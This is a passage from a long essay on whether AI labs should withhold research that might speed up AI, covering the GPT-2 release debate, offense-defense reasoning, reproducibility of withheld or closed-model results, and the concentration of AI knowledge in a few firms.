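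OpenAI's staff answered that they were not highly confident the model would do more good than harm, and Askell and Brundage said they had considered giving vetted researchers access. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and a former OpenAI intern, defended their caution in *OpenAI's GPT-2*. Lowe argued that an automated writer could let people without much money run large disinformation campaigns, and that "a small subset" of machine-learning papers now had the potential for misuse. Lowe proposed a safety checklist for authors but left open where to draw the line between harmless and dangerous research. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied to Zhang in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) that text differs from photographs because people use it for almost all their communication. If fake comments flood a forum, knowing that they exist doesn't help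 anyone pick out the real ones.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, was torn about releasing GPT-2 because he thought release would bring misuse sooner but withholding the model would leave the public with fewer defences. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he guessed that copying the model would cost about $100,000, which a foreign government could easily pay but a small organisation could not.

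### Which arguments carry over

The table sorts the main arguments for release by whether they also answer the worry that publishing speeds up AI.

| Argument for release | Against misuse hazard | Against acceleration hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders need to study the model | Works where a defence is possible | Mostly fails, because there is no attack to stop |
| Public awareness weakens the threat | Works for some kinds of deception | Fails, because awareness does not slow development |
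| Academics lose access | Applies | Applies |
| Others will soon build the same thing | Applies | Applies |
| Withholding has no natural end | Applies where no repair is coming | Applies |
| Openness makes the field progress faster | A benefit to weigh against the harm | The harm itself |

The argument about defenders was disputed even in its original setting. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to show that such a model could also detect it. But in August 2019 OpenAI reported that automatic detectors reached accuracies only in the low to mid 90s, while a working system would probably need at least 99.9 percent. The argument works against acceleration hazard only if it is recast as a claim that safety researchers need published methods for their own work.

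The complaint about academics still applies because it concerns who bears the burden when research is withheld, whatever the reason. However, it supports access for academics more than release to everyone, and the EFF itself asked OpenAI for at least academic access. A lab can let university researchers study a model's weights without helping its rivals much, but limiting a training method to academics is harder because any researcher who learns it can easily describe it to others.

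Zhang's praise of rapid progress has the same weakness here as Dietterich's case for open access, because someone who fears acceleration would read it as evidence for the speed-up premise.

### Attackers, defenders and time

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out when publication helps defenders more than attackers. It helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. It helps defenders if they would not have found the knowledge themselves, more people then work on a defence, an effective defence exists, and that defence is easy to spread.

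Software flaws usually meet the conditions for defence, because a company can often write a repair within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system with one that had no master key. Shevlane and Dafoe thought much AI misuse resembled the locks. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it.

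This weighing changes when the worry is acceleration, because a faster optimiser has no attackers. The frontier labs that would use it to build more capable systems also employ safety researchers. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest extending their framework to accidents by replacing attackers with people who are negligent or who put other goals ahead of safety. The main defence is then to fix the technology itself, if necessary before publishing it. For example, a team whose text generator produces obscenities could hold it back until it has solved the problem. This defence doesn't apply to an optimiser that works well, because there is no defect to fix.

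Publishing details of a software flaw gives defenders information they need. Safety researchers also need time, and publication can leave them less of it by speeding up AI development. *Against racing to AGI* argues that faster development shortens the time they have at each level of capability. A published optimiser also makes their experiments cheaper, so the balance depends on whether they gain more from those experiments than they lose in time. This is a different question from whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

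Shevlane and Dafoe left the wider benefits of science out of their framework but warned that these might outweigh a loss in security. A researcher worried about misuse can hope to keep those benefits while blocking the attack, perhaps by releasing a medical application without the underlying model. Separating the benefits from the harm is more difficult when the worry is acceleration, because all of the harm and much of the benefit come from more capable AI.

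Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the excuse that a paper adds only a little to what others have published. They said an author should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If the concern is misuse, the answer is manageable, because the field would withhold a limited number of tools. If the concern is acceleration, both sides can use the question. A defender of restraint can point out that a thousand two-day gains add up to more than five years, so no author can dismiss one paper as too small to matter. An objector can reply that if everyone followed the same rule, most publication in machine learning would stop. A fair comparison has to weigh the speed-up from all those papers against the loss of all of them.

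### Whether a threshold can limit the argument

A defender can avoid this result by withholding only the few findings that matter most, which could be judged by the size of their effect, their novelty or their closeness to the frontier. Many people who worry about the pace of AI seem to have large effects in mind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes the signatories of an open letter on the subject as mostly content with progress that is very fast by historical standards, but opposed to something far faster.

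The most direct criterion is the size of the improvement. A field might agree to withhold any method worth more than a month of ordinary progress. If the computing power needed for training falls sixfold a year, that rule would cover methods that save about 14 percent or more. But estimates of the yearly fall range from threefold to 60-fold, so the threshold could be anywhere from 9 to 29 percent. The inventors of a method that saves 20 percent would not know whether the rule applied to it, even if they had measured the saving perfectly.

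Often they can't measure it well either. Perplexity scores how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 lowered the record only from 18.3 to 17.48, and Shevlane quotes a researcher who joked on Twitter that this gain had made GPT-2 dangerous. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use a long passage to predict a word, GPT-2 lowered the record from 99 to 8.6. Someone applying a threshold to GPT-2 could have reached either answer, depending on the test. Some large effects also become clear only later. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2, presented it mainly as an advance in machine translation.

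Novelty would have been a poor guide to GPT-2's importance. Lowe and Howard both thought the model was important, but agreed that it contained no real algorithmic advance, since OpenAI had mainly made an existing kind of model larger. OpenAI announced the model but withheld the weights. Howard thought that showing what is possible may be the most important step in developing a technology. If so, the announcement probably sped up AI more than releasing the weights could have. By August 2019, according to OpenAI's timeline, Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the original. Nvidia might have done this without the announcement, but withholding the weights clearly did not prevent it.

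Closeness to the frontier is a more promising criterion, because it would exempt most university research. *A BOTEC estimating the effects of an AI capabilities project*, a back-of-the-envelope calculation, started from the effect of an average project. In a later comment, its author found it plausible that frontier research speeds up AI much more than other capability work does, and that most of it happens at major labs. In that case, the author conceded, the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular project. But outsiders can't see where the frontier is when labs keep their methods secret. A professor about to publish a faster optimiser can't tell whether it would save every lab a lot of compute or whether they have all been using it for a year.

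Some safety researchers have tried to judge such effects before publishing. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls the general progress that comes with safety work "capabilities externalities", and asks safety researchers to show that their work improves the balance between safety and capability. This standard is a ratio, so it does not depend on the size of a paper's contribution. A questionnaire based on the idea asks whether a paper helps with any of a long list of goals, including efficiency, reasoning, planning and optimisation. The list covers most of machine learning, which is reasonable for a warning to safety researchers but would be very broad as a rule for everyone else.

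The published answers are candid but don't settle much. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presents ways to read and adjust a model's internal workings, argues that its methods only nudge the behaviour of a fixed model and so do not improve general capabilities "in any broad way". *The Expertise Problem* (2022), on learning from specialised human feedback, concedes that better methods of this kind may make leading systems more capable and hasten the danger. It was published anyway, and the questionnaire provided no way to estimate the size of that effect. Published answers also can't show how often the questionnaire leads researchers to withhold a paper, because the answers for withheld papers don't get published.

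Shevlane identifies two further obstacles. The first is that progress usually accumulates over many papers, so it is hard to say which one crosses a line. An employee of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works on publication norms, admitted to having no good answer. The second is that authors can't call their work dangerously powerful without seeming to boast, and many researchers saw OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as boasting. Shevlane and Dafoe would judge a whole line of research instead of a single paper, partly because later work can remove a model's weaknesses. Reviewers would then be less likely to miss a dangerous series of small steps, but the problem of scope would return, since a line of research may contain hundreds of papers with tiny effects.

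A frontier lab can apply a threshold more easily than a university group can. It can try a new method on its own large models, measure the saving and compare it with the improvements it normally makes in a year. If the method halves the cost of training, the lab will know before anyone else, and the effect will exceed a one-month threshold at any of the estimated rates of progress. A rule limited to findings of that size would exempt almost all academic work, but it would also rely on companies to judge their own most valuable discoveries using measurements that outsiders can't see.

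## Whether withheld results can be checked

A lab that withholds a training method because it is powerful also withholds the evidence that it is powerful. Nobody outside the lab can run the method and find mistakes in it, so a mistake may last for years. A government that wants to know how fast AI is improving has to rely on the lab's own claims. Objectors say the balance premise ignores that the public, besides going without the finding, can't tell whether the lab really found anything.

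How much this matters depends on the kind of check outsiders would make, because different checks require different things from the lab.

### Three ways to check a result

| Check | What the checker does | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the result | Runs the original code on the original data | Code, data, settings and software versions |
| Reproducing it from the description | Writes new code by following the paper | Suitable data and a description that includes every important setting |
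| Confirming it on new data | Tries the finished system on cases that played no part in building it | Fresh test cases and access to the system, by download or over the internet |

Researchers disagree about what to call these checks. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) calls work "reproducible" if it passes the first check and "replicable" if it holds up on new data. The Association for Computing Machinery uses "replicability" for something closer to the second, where another team gets the same result with tools it built independently.

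The checks also catch different mistakes. Running the original code will expose a misreported number, but it will also repeat any bug in the code. Someone who writes new code from the description may notice the bug. New data can reveal that a result depended on some quirk of the old data.

The third check is the most useful to a lab with secrets, because people can test a finished model without knowing how its developer made it. Claims about training methods are harder to check. To confirm on new data that a method halves the cost of training, someone has to train models with it, which requires knowing the method.

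### What checking has found

In 2019 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began telling authors that they expected, but didn't require, code with accepted papers that tested a new algorithm. They also gave authors a checklist about their methods and invited volunteers to try to reproduce accepted papers. According to Pineau and colleagues, the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to 74.4 percent in 2019. Volunteers from 73 institutions took on 173 papers.

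Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers. Reviewers reported that code was available in 5,298 cases, but they looked at it in only 2,255 and found it useful in 1,315. They wished they had code in 3,881 cases where it was missing, which is more than the number of cases where they looked at available code.

They also cite a 2019 study by Raff, who tried to replicate 255 papers and succeeded with 63.5 percent. The success rate was 85 percent when the original authors helped and 4 percent when they didn't respond. Authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to help, which would exaggerate the difference. Even so, the gap suggests that papers often leave out information needed to check their results.

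The best evidence that serious errors survive peer review concerns data leakage. This happens when a model's training or test data give it information it would not have in real use, which inflates its scores. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews that had found leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 fields. They regard this as a lower bound because most of the reviews examined only the papers' text, not their code. By May 2024, Princeton University's running list of such cases had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

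Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Several papers in top political science journals had claimed that complex machine-learning models greatly outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Every one of those papers contained leakage, and after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) wrote in a preprint of the work that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. Their AI Snake Oil blog post, *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, describes a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that gathered over 600 citations before anyone found the leakage in it.

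This evidence bears only indirectly on capability findings. Kapoor and Narayanan studied scientists who use machine learning to investigate other subjects, and deliberately left out research on machine-learning methods. Frontier labs also have a strong reason to catch their own mistakes, because a method that doesn't work will waste an expensive training run. A false belief about a secret method probably wouldn't last long inside the lab, but it could last much longer among investors, officials and academics who had only heard about the method.

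### Two disputes in *Nature*

In 2020 a team at Google reported in *Nature* that its AI system could outperform radiologists in some kinds of breast-cancer screening. The team didn't release the code, saying it depended too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware. Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues replied in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (2020) that nobody could rebuild the system from the paper. The system consisted of three neural networks, and the critics looked for the basic training settings of each, such as the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each step. Of the 16 settings that applied, the paper omitted eight and left one unclear.

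Google's researchers then supplied the missing settings. They also noted that any researcher could apply for access to their largest source of scans, a database that Google had helped fund. They still wouldn't release the model, arguing that people might misuse an unapproved medical device, that the model's weights might expose private patient data, and that companies need to be able to earn money from such work. They said the unreleased code was mostly infrastructure and had little scientific value.

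The exchange made it much easier to reproduce the work from its description, but other researchers still couldn't test Google's own model on new scans. Haibe-Kains and colleagues had proposed that researchers who must keep their data private instead publish the model's predictions alongside the correct answers, so that others could redo the statistics. That would reveal very little about how to build the model, so a lab worried about acceleration could do it too.

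A larger dispute followed in May 2024, when *Nature* published the paper on AlphaFold 3. Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery partner Isomorphic Labs had built the model to predict how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. DeepMind had released the code for AlphaFold 2, but the new paper came with only pseudocode, an outline of the program that computers can't run. Scientists could use the model through a website, which at first allowed ten predictions a day.

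Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reported that Roland Dunbrack, a peer reviewer of the AlphaFold 3 paper, had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. He and other researchers wrote to the journal in protest. They complained that the website accepted only certain molecules, so nobody could test one of the paper's central claims, that the model worked on new drug-like compounds. They estimated that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* reported that the letter had over 1,000 signatures by the end of the month.

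*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, answered that the journal sometimes allows authors to withhold code, and mentioned biosecurity among the factors it considers. But John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, reportedly told the press that DeepMind and Isomorphic had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the small added risk. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which reprints part of a *Nature* news story, says DeepMind initially described the website as a balance between access for research and its commercial interests. After the protest, DeepMind promised to release the model within six months. In November 2024 it made the code available to anyone for non-commercial use, and the weights to academics who asked for them.

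Meanwhile Mohammed AlQuraishi, a systems biologist at Columbia University, had started rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from the pseudocode. The Science News article *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* later reported on OpenFold3, an independent open version. Scientists with enough skill and time could therefore use the description, and withholding the code mostly delayed their checks rather than preventing them.

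A description detailed enough for academics to reproduce a method would also let a rival lab reproduce it. This makes it difficult to answer the objection that withheld results can't be checked while still holding back methods that could speed up AI progress.

Some AlphaFold critics had a narrower complaint. Anshul Kundaje, a geneticist and computer scientist at Stanford, said companies have no obligation to reveal how their products work, but a paper nobody can verify is an advertisement and shouldn't appear as peer-reviewed science. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* suggested that DeepMind should have posted a preprint, or even a blog post, until it was ready to release everything.

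This version of the objection allows a lab to say nothing about a method, since the lab then hasn't asked anyone to believe the method works. It applies when a lab announces a result and takes the credit but hides the method. Such an announcement may also defeat the purpose of hiding the method, if Howard was right about GPT-2 that showing what is possible can be the most important step.

### Closed models as scientific instruments

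Secrecy also affects researchers who have no interest in building AI but use commercial language models in their work. With a closed model, they can send text to the company's servers and read the answers, but they can't download the weights. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, identify three problems with drawing scientific conclusions from such a model:

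- The company may change the model or withdraw it. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60 percent between versions released in March and June 2023.
- The product usually includes more than a language model, such as hidden instructions, filters or web search, and an outsider can't tell which part produced a result.
- The company reveals too little. To find out whether a model has learned grammar, for example, researchers like to compare the probabilities it gives to a correct sentence and a slightly wrong one, and closed models generally don't disclose those.

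Developers often retire models that published research relies on. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, analysed the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers, which contained 8,931 mentions of specific models. Commercial closed models made up 77.7 percent of the mentions. In about 42 percent, the developer had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to do so within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after Anthropic had retired it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes an experiment that used 15 models in late May and early June 2026. By mid-August, ten of them had disappeared from the service that hosted them, so nobody could repeat the experiment as designed.

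In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce published studies that used commercial language models. They started with 85 studies from two software-engineering conferences in 2024. Only 18 used OpenAI's models and came with code and data that looked complete, and only five of those would run. They couldn't fully reproduce any of the five. One had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9 percent of test programs from Python into other languages, but in 15 new runs the success rate never exceeded 56 percent. The original paper hadn't specified the exact version of GPT-4, so the difference might come from the model or from a mistake in the study, and there is no longer a good way to find out which.

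Angermeir and colleagues don't put most of the blame on AI companies, though. Of the 85 studies, 35 released no code or data, and another 15 released too little to be usable. Withdrawn models were the only obstacle specific to commercial models, and they affected at least four of the 18 studies that had looked complete. Academics who complain about secretive labs could make their own work much easier to check. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends that any study of a closed model also include at least one open model, so that part of the study remains repeatable.

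Open weights solve the first of Michaelov and colleagues' problems if researchers save a copy of the model, and they largely solve the other two. But they don't reveal how the developer trained the model. James Landay, the head of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, argues in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that outsiders also need the training data to test or reproduce that work. Weights alone are therefore enough for a biologist who needs a stable research tool, but not for someone who doubts a claim about training.

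Labs could exercise restraint while causing very little of this damage. Companies mostly retire old models because they have newer products to sell. A lab could keep a three-year-old model available, or even release its weights, without helping its rivals much at the frontier. The acceleration argument therefore doesn't justify withdrawing the model, and the lab has good reason to keep it available because other people's research would suffer without it.

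### The claim that a method is too powerful to publish

A lab worried about misuse can often demonstrate the danger without revealing how to cause it. If it says its model can break into a hospital's computers, it can show the hospital's engineers, with their permission. Acceleration hazard is harder to demonstrate. A training method that halves costs is dangerous because of the saving, and the evidence for the saving is a comparison between models trained with and without the method. A lab that keeps all of this secret asks outsiders to take the inventors' word that the method is powerful.

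There are good reasons to want more than that. Pineau and colleagues cite several studies in which supposedly better methods did no better than older ones once researchers tuned both equally carefully. Inventors naturally put more work into their own idea and, like those of the faster optimiser, may have tested it only on small models. If the method were published, other teams would soon find out whether the saving was real. Without that check, officials might plan for a sudden jump in AI progress that never comes.

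A defender can answer that nobody else has to believe the lab. The acceleration argument is advice to the discoverers, who have seen the experiments and can judge for themselves how much publishing would speed up progress. If they are wrong, they have withheld something of little value, so the world has lost little. But if the lab wants something from other people, such as credit for its restraint, matching restraint from its competitors, or a law based on its account of how fast AI is moving, those people are entitled to ask for evidence.

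### Confirming a result without its recipe

People can often confirm a result without knowing how anyone got it, which is the best reply to the whole objection. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that he had used the company's model Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to send each point in space to a point. It says that if a number called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the original. Alpöge posted three polynomials in *x*, *y* and *z* that form a map whose determinant is −2 everywhere. The map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). No map can undo that, because it would have to send one point back to two places.

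Anyone can check the counterexample with school algebra and patience. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, notes that the community validated it, and that leading mathematicians and the popular science press were covering it within a day. Checking it didn't require Claude's weights or Anthropic's training methods. People can also check a longer proof without these if its author writes it in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step.

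Tests on unseen questions can also help check claims about what a model can do. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that machine-learning competitions largely avoid leakage because an independent party prepares the data and keeps the test set hidden until the end. A lab could submit a secret model to such a test. Michaelov and colleagues accept that a closed model can provide an existence proof, meaning evidence that some system can do a task at a certain level. They are much more doubtful about using closed models for comparisons or general claims about performance, because the model may change and the product may contain hidden parts. A test also can't show that a model will never do something. One dangerous answer proves that a model can give dangerous advice, but a model that has given a thousand safe answers might still do so.

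These methods are least useful for checking the claim on which the acceleration argument depends, that a new method saves computing power. A high score shows that a lab has a good model, but not whether the lab trained it with a new method and little computing power or an old method and a lot. To check the saving, someone independent would have to watch the lab train two models, one with the new method and one without, measure the computing power each used, and give both the same hidden test. Outside evaluators with enough access could do this and publish the size of the saving without describing the method. They would still need to check that the lab had tuned the old method as carefully as the new one, which would mean closely examining the secret details of both.

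## Whether restraint concentrates knowledge in a few firms

A lab that withholds a finding because it might speed up AI usually keeps using the finding itself, which gives it an advantage over everyone else. Objectors fear that if labs do this often enough, a few companies will control an extremely powerful technology, and nobody outside those companies will know enough to question them. They say that preventing this is one of the benefits of publication, and that the balance premise leaves it out.

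### How a withheld finding adds to a lab's lead

Suppose two rival labs each spend $1 billion on training, and a university group spends $1 million. One of the labs discovers a method that halves the cost of training. If it publishes the method, all three can do twice as much training with the same money, and their relative positions stay the same. If it keeps the method secret, its effective budget rises to $2 billion, which is twice its rival's and 2,000 times the university group's, up from 1,000 times.

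The lead can then sustain itself. Customers prefer the better model, and their payments buy more computing power. The model also speeds up the lab's own research. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) cite OpenAI's figure that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day its median researcher works. They add that these researchers use models months ahead of any available to the public.

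Other researchers then want to join the labs, because the best methods and models are there. Chandar and Frazier, who stayed at their universities, describe friends and colleagues leaving for what they call the "Silicon Tower". As experts leave, universities become less able to build competing systems or to judge the labs' claims about their own. This also hurts governments, which need advisers who don't work for the companies they are trying to regulate.

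### Howard and Konwinski on concentrated power

Jeremy Howard was torn about the release of GPT-2 in 2019, but by 2023 he firmly favored openness. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) attacked proposals to license the developers of the most capable models. Howard argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of harm, just as nobody can make a harmless computer or pen. Regulators who insisted on safe models would therefore have to keep the models themselves from the public and allow access only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT.

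People at the companies would still have the full models, which they could study from the inside and retrain for any purpose. Howard expected them to pull further and further ahead, because better AI helps people build better AI. Large companies had other advantages. Google, for example, had more data than anyone else and designed its own chips. Ambitious people would try to join these companies or steal their models, and society would split into "haves" and "have-nots". Howard thought such a large gap in power would probably end in violence. He also cited a warning by Narayanan and Kapoor that security could suffer if everyone relied on the same few models. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development.

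Howard was writing about laws and access to models, but much of his argument also applies to a withheld training method, since the method would help the lab build its next model faster. Unlike a licensing law, though, a secret stops keeping newcomers out once another team makes the same discovery. Howard wrote that the basic ideas behind the models of 2023 fitted in a few lines of code and that there were fairly obvious ways to improve them. If so, labs would find it hard to keep such secrets for long.

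Howard's account of AI improving AI also gives some support to the premise that publication speeds up AI progress, because a published method would start the same process in every lab at once. Howard was not very worried about speed because he thought society had time. He cited an analysis that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1 percent. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years could accept his whole account of concentration and still think speed is the greater danger.

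Andy Konwinski made a similar case in 2026, when the leading labs had become more secretive. His Laude Institute held a one-day meeting called Open Frontier on June 30 at the Exploratorium, a San Francisco science museum. According to Heath, Konwinski told the researchers and executives there that the frontier was closing "through a series of decisions" made by people like them. He published his essay on the subject the next day.

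Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he understands why this makes people want to limit access. But he objects that the limits let a few private companies decide who may work on the best systems and which research they may do, which he calls a "permissioned frontier". He thinks many of the labs' leaders are thoughtful, but that "good intentions are not a governance system". In an interview with Heath, he used the phrase "feudalism with better branding" to describe a future in which everyone rents AI from two or three companies.

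Konwinski's main historical example is the internet. Established telecommunications and computing companies had good reason to build a closed network, but engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed systems that anyone could build on, and industries followed. The comparison works better for ideas than for finished AI systems, because anyone with a cheap computer could run a website, while Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars.

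He takes this difference seriously, and he proposes much more than publishing papers. He wants a "research commons", funded by governments, donors and companies, where scientists from many institutions would share large amounts of computing power and have access to the best models. He doesn't expect it to match the largest labs' budgets, but hopes that having fewer resources will lead its researchers to ideas the labs have overlooked. He also says he is not asking for openness at all costs, so someone could agree with nearly all of his essay and still think that a lab should keep a particular training method secret.

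### Concentration began before the secrecy

Companies came to dominate AI research during years when they were publishing most of their findings. MIT IDE's *New Article* introduces a well-known study of this shift, published in *Science* in 2023 by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. They found that 21 percent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2004, and almost 70 percent did in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry author also rose, from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020.

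A second study, the Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, used US census data to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. It found that the share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. Over roughly the same period, annual pay for the top 1 percent in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million after inflation, compared with a rise from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. Moves from universities to industry sped up around 2017, the year Google openly published its transformer paper.

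Secrecy can't explain most of this, because there was much less of it at the time. Pay and computing power are more likely causes. Openness may even have helped companies recruit. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that they attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. A lab that breaks this promise may find it harder to hire people who care about scientific recognition, which would slightly weaken the mechanism objectors describe. But the pay is hard to refuse, since Heath reports that labs now pay more than ten times what universities do, compared with two or three times a decade ago.

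Researchers who move to industry take much of their knowledge out of public view. The census study found that they published 65 percent fewer papers a year afterwards and obtained 530 percent more patents. Universities are also losing some of their most promising researchers. In *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, Schneier cites a 2025 model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that the work of those who move becomes less novel and less influential. This may partly reflect secrecy, because a study of publications can't measure work that companies don't publish.

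Companies' share of published research has fallen since about 2020. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five AI conferences and found that the share of papers with an industry author had declined from a peak between 2018 and 2021. The remaining industry papers had become better documented, and the study suggested that companies may now publish mainly when the code and data no longer give them an advantage. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of papers with industry funding had fallen by 14 percent since 2020, while other researchers engaged more with such papers. Companies can therefore publish a smaller share of the research and still have more influence over what others study.

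Start-ups contribute very little to the literature. John Ioannidis, a Stanford scientist who studies how research works, drew attention in 2015 to the lack of peer-reviewed research from Theranos, a blood-testing company whose data later proved fraudulent. In July 2026, Ioannidis and colleagues posted a preprint on bioRxiv that examined whether AI start-ups also publish little research. They counted papers and preprints whose first or corresponding author worked at one of the 317 private AI companies worth more than $1 billion that existed between 1998 and 2025.

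More than half of the AI start-ups covered in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese news report, had never published a research paper (Xu, 2026). The rest had produced 2,077 papers between them, a third of which were preprints. They accounted for about one in a thousand AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI received almost 40 percent of the start-ups' citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers.

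These numbers are weaker evidence of secrecy than they appear. A start-up that builds products from other companies' models may have no important finding to withhold. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, pointed out that many companies announce research in blog posts and technical reports, which the study didn't count. Ghosh thought where a company published mattered less than whether it released enough code, data or weights for others to check and extend its work.

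### What companies disclose about their models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closer to measuring what Ghosh had in mind. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how their main model is built, tested and used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports an average score of 40 across 13 companies, down from 58 the year before. Percy Liang, one of the index's creators, also leads the open-model project Marin, so he is not neutral in this debate.

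The drop in the average exaggerates the change. The 2025 edition asked different questions and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. The average in 2023 was 37, so the industry as a whole is about as open as when the index began. But some companies did become less open. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points in a year and Meta's by 29. Among the six companies that appeared in all three editions, those two went from the most open in 2023 to the least open in 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it used for training, but stopped in 2025.

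Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that industry produced more than 90 percent of notable models in 2025 and that the most capable models were the least transparent. According to Fudan University's summary of the report, 80 of the 95 notable models released that year came without their training code, and only four were fully open-source. These findings support the claim that knowledge of how to build the best systems is becoming more concentrated.

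Open weights don't necessarily reverse this. Wan and colleagues found that developers of open models tended to disclose more than developers of closed ones, but that three of the most influential open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30. Anyone can use these companies' models, but the companies keep most of the knowledge of how to make better ones.

The index also offers some clues about why companies keep secrets. If they mainly feared speeding up AI, they would mostly withhold methods, code and training details, and disclose the rest. They do withhold those things, but according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), ten of the 13 companies also disclosed none of the key information about their environmental impact. That silence could have more than one explanation, since energy figures might help a rival estimate the size of a training run.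 But xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney also shared nothing about their models' risks, and it is harder to see how describing those would speed up anyone's research.

Anthropic, which has said that it withholds research to avoid speeding up AI, disclosed almost everything that OpenAI disclosed, and more. This suggests that worry about acceleration isn't what separates the more secretive companies from the more open ones. It doesn't prove that Anthropic publishes more of its research, because the index can't cover findings known only inside a company.

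### Safety or commerce

OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for revealing so little about GPT-4, and industry observers disagreed about which mattered more. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever's prediction that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI "is just not wise". It also notes other observers' point that companies became secretive at about the time their models became commercially valuable. Both accounts may be true, since a model powerful enough to raise safety concerns probably also has commercial value.

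The reports about Google DeepMind point more clearly to a commercial motive. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the lab had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the changes were meant to protect the company's edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the newspaper's report, which describes the new rules. Papers on generative AI that DeepMind considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers "for general use now".

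According to Berkowitz in *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind defended the process by saying that researchers learned early on which work they could publish, so they didn't waste effort, and that the lab still published hundreds of papers a year.

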